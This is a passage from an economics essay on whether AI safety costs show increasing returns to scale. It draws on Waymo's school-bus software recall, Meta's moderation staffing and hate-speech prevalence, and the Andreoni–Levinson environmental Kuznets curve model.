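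Cities bear part of the cost of supervision. If a passenger falls asleep and doesn't respond, company rules often require the assistant to call the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to the hospital. At the same rate per ride, a service ten times as large would generate about 990 calls. A taxi driver would have woken the passenger. Waymo saves the driver's wages, but Austin's paramedics take on some of the driver's work, and Waymo's costs don't include that expense.

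### One software repair for 3,067 cars

A repair to Waymo's software protects every car that runs it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that began in August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo decided on an urgent repair on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 cars by 17 November. The police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

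The engineering for this repair would have cost about the same for 300 cars as for 30,000. But every car had the fault. Waymo widely introduced the software in mid-September, and by mid-November the fleet, at two million miles a week, had driven about 18 million more miles. As with jailbreaks, a larger fleet would have needed a faster repair to keep total harm down.

Installing a repair in every car also doesn't guarantee that it works. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this repair was adequate. Most of the known violations came after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

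Waymo's cars have shown further faults in new places and conditions. After cars drove into standing water, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather as an interim fix, and NHTSA (2026) records that every affected car had the update by 20 April. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a repair. A fleet-wide restriction takes little engineering, but the company loses trips, and it loses more of them as the service grows.

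Waymo's software changes often, which makes it more like AI services than aircraft are. But Waymo has advantages that a chatbot developer lacks. It owns every car and can take all of them off the road, and a car can usually pull over when its software is uncertain. People seldom gain anything by tricking a car into passing a school bus. Driving is difficult, but it is a much narrower task than handling the range of requests people make of a general-purpose AI.

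### Moderation at Meta

Meta's social networks are more like AI services, because people can post almost anything, and spammers and fraudsters adapt to enforcement. In May 2017, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would add 3,000 people to the 4,500 who reviewed reported content. By 2020 it had about 15,000 reviewers, many of them employed by contractors.

| Measure | Early 2017 | Early 2020 | Change |
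|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's monthly users | 1.94 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.3 times |
| Content reviewers | 4,500 | about 15,000 | 3.3 times |
| Users per reviewer | 431,000 | 173,000 | 0.4 times |

These figures imply a cost elasticity of about 4, far worse than constant returns, but that number reflects a rise in safety standards as well as growth. Facebook faced severe criticism over election interference and violent content, and much of the hiring went toward raising safety above its 2017 level.

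Over the next few years, Meta's reported safety and security spending barely changed. In 2021, the company said it spent about $5 billion a year and had 40,000 people working in the area. Zuckerberg gave the US Senate about the same two figures in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of people using at least one of Meta's services each day rose from 2.8 billion to 3.2 billion. Spending per daily user therefore fell by roughly a tenth, which could reflect economies of scale, better software or less protection.

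To tell these apart, we would need a consistent measure of harm. The nearest thing is Meta's estimate of prevalence, the share of content views that include a violation. The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell from 10 or 11 views per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 to three per 10,000 a year later. The number of users rose by only 6%, so if views per user stayed about the same, total views of hate speech fell by roughly 70%. Meta credited its detection software, which would make the decline a result of progress over time rather than of size. Meta also measures prevalence itself and decides what counts as hate speech. In January 2025 it narrowed some of its rules and announced that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. Later costs and harm rates therefore reflect a different standard.

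The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their number of EU users, their number of moderators for each official EU language, and error rates for automated moderation. Outsiders can therefore compare staffing for large and small languages within the same company, at the same date and with the same technology. If German had ten times as many users as a smaller language but only five times as many moderators, that would suggest either economies of scale or worse service for German speakers. The law doesn't require platforms to report how common harmful content is in each language, so the reports alone aren't enough to tell which. Moderators who work in several languages and images that need no translation also make the comparison less precise.

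Platforms also get unpaid help from their millions of users, who see public posts and report the bad ones. This help grows with the service. Private chatbots don't get it, because usually only the user sees the conversation, and someone using a chatbot to plan a fraud won't report themselves.

### When increasing returns are enough to reduce pollution

Economists have long debated whether pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. In *The Simple Analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Andreoni and Levinson (2001) showed that increasing returns in cleaning up are enough to produce this pattern, even if people don't care more about the environment as they get richer and governments don't improve.

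In their model, a person divides income M between consumption C and environmental effort E. Each unit of consumption creates one unit of pollution, and effort removes some of it:

P = C − C^α × E^β

The second term is abatement, the amount of pollution removed. (α and β apply only to this model.) If consumption and effort both double, abatement is multiplied by 2^(α + β), so abatement has increasing returns when α + β is greater than 1.

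Suppose a unit of pollution does as much harm as a unit of consumption does good. The person then does best by spending the same share of income on effort at every income level, β/(α + β). Substituting this into the formula gives

P = sM − kM^(α + β)

where s is the share of income that goes to consumption, and k is a positive constant that depends only on α and β. The first term is the pollution created and the second is the pollution removed. With increasing returns, the second term grows faster and eventually catches up with the first.

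For example, if α and β are both 0.6, half of income always goes to environmental effort. At incomes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, pollution is 0.037, 0.055, 0.067 and 0.035. It rises through the first two doublings of income and falls by almost half in the third, even though the share spent on the environment stays the same. With constant returns, pollution would stay proportional to income, and with decreasing returns it would eventually grow faster than income.

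This differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation, in which risk falls because people devote a growing share of their resources to safety. If AI safeguards had strong enough increasing returns, a developer could eventually reduce total harm while spending a constant share of revenue on them.

Andreoni and Levinson supported the assumption of increasing returns with US data on industry spending on pollution control. One obvious reason for such returns is that one big filter on a power station usually costs less than many small ones with the same total capacity. But a cost advantage for large plants doesn't show that increasing returns caused national pollution to fall.

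The US Environmental Protection Agency reports that combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the US economy grew by 272%. Pollution per dollar of output therefore fell by about 94%. The Clean Air Act limits the concentration of pollutants in the air, which depends on total emissions, so the standard was closer to a constant limit on total pollution than to a constant limit on pollution per unit of output.

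However, the costs don't look like increasing returns. In 2011, the agency estimated that complying with the act's 1990 amendments cost $20 billion in 2000 and would cost $65 billion in 2020, after adjusting for inflation. The estimated cost more than tripled, while the economy grew by about 40%. The rules became stricter over the period, so there could still be increasing returns at a fixed standard. But the figures suggest that air got cleaner largely because the law made companies spend more.

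The main criticism, made by Stern (2004) in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, is that the curve's statistical foundation is very weak. Stern also pointed out that some developing countries adopt rich countries' environmental standards after a short delay, while still much poorer than the rich countries were when they adopted them. This suggests that knowledge and regulation spread over time, whatever a country's income.

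The model also lets abatement remove all pollution, which is a problem when applying it to AI. In the example above, pollution reaches zero at an income of 2, and the formula gives negative pollution beyond that. In practice, the last traces of pollution are harder to remove, and AI safeguards that share a weakness leave a minimum rate of harm that more spending can't reduce. Total harm could then fall for a while as a service grew and later start rising again. Attackers also look for the weakest AI safeguard, a problem that sulfur dioxide controls don't face.
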